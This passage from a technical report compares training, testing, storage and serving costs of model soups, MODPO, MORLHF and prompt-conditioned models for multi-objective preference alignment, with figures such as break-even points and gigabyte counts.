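| MODPO | 44.0 | 264.0 | 220.0 |
| Soup, reinforcement learning | 27.6 | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| Soup, DPO | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Conditioned model | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

With DPO specialists, a soup costs less than MODPO for three or more weightings. The break-even point of about seven therefore depends mainly on the difference in cost between reinforcement learning and DPO. A developer who wants MODPO's quality at many weightings has to spend more than a soup would cost. Developers who choose a soup can save a lot by avoiding reinforcement learning.

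The ranking changes when the developer needs only one weighting, as for most released models. Joint training then takes one run and a soup takes $M$ runs, so merging uses more compute unless the specialists already exist. Command A needed only one weighting, so the organisational benefits of merging were especially important there.

These figures exclude testing. Every model on the front needs a test, whichever method produced it, and a soup needs extra tests if the developer has to search for good coefficients. Khan and colleagues could build a merged model in seconds and test it in about a minute. At that rate, testing all 156 models in their study took more than two and a half hours, while each joint training run took less than 30 minutes.

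### Adding an objective later

The table's last column counts only the new work. Models that give the third objective no weight can stay as they are, so MORLHF and MODPO need 55 new runs instead of 66. The figure for the conditioned model may be too low because its repeated run could take longer with three objectives than with two.

When a developer wants only one model, joint training saves compute if all the data is ready at the start, but separate training saves it if requirements keep changing. In the Laya experiment, the four specialists trained on a total of 13,998 examples per pass, because each specialist's data included the same original 2,818. The joint model trained on 5,544, about 60% fewer. If the four skills had arrived one at a time and the developer had retrained the joint model after each, the four joint runs would have used a total of about 18,000 examples per pass, more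 than the specialists.

### Memory and text generation

Storage follows the same pattern as training. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so eleven full MODPO models take 154 gigabytes, two specialists take 28, and a conditioned model takes 14. These differences are small when training adapters, as Zhou and colleagues did, but matter more when storing full copies of a large model. Each of Command A's specialists would take 222 gigabytes at this precision, so a set of six would take about 1.3 terabytes, although users need only the merged model.

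Serving many users at once is harder with a soup. Each set of merging coefficients gives a different model, so a server has to hold several merged models or send each user to the one closest to their preferred weighting. If the specialists are adapters, the server can run the shared base model once and mix the adapters separately for each request. A model that takes the weighting in its prompt avoids the problem because one copy can handle requests with different weightings at the same time.

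Multi-objective decoding with two specialists of equal size doubles the compute needed to generate text. Training those specialists instead of eleven MORLHF models saves about 124 GPU hours. The extra decoding compute cancels that saving once the system has generated as much text as a single model could in 124 GPU hours, or about five days on one GPU.
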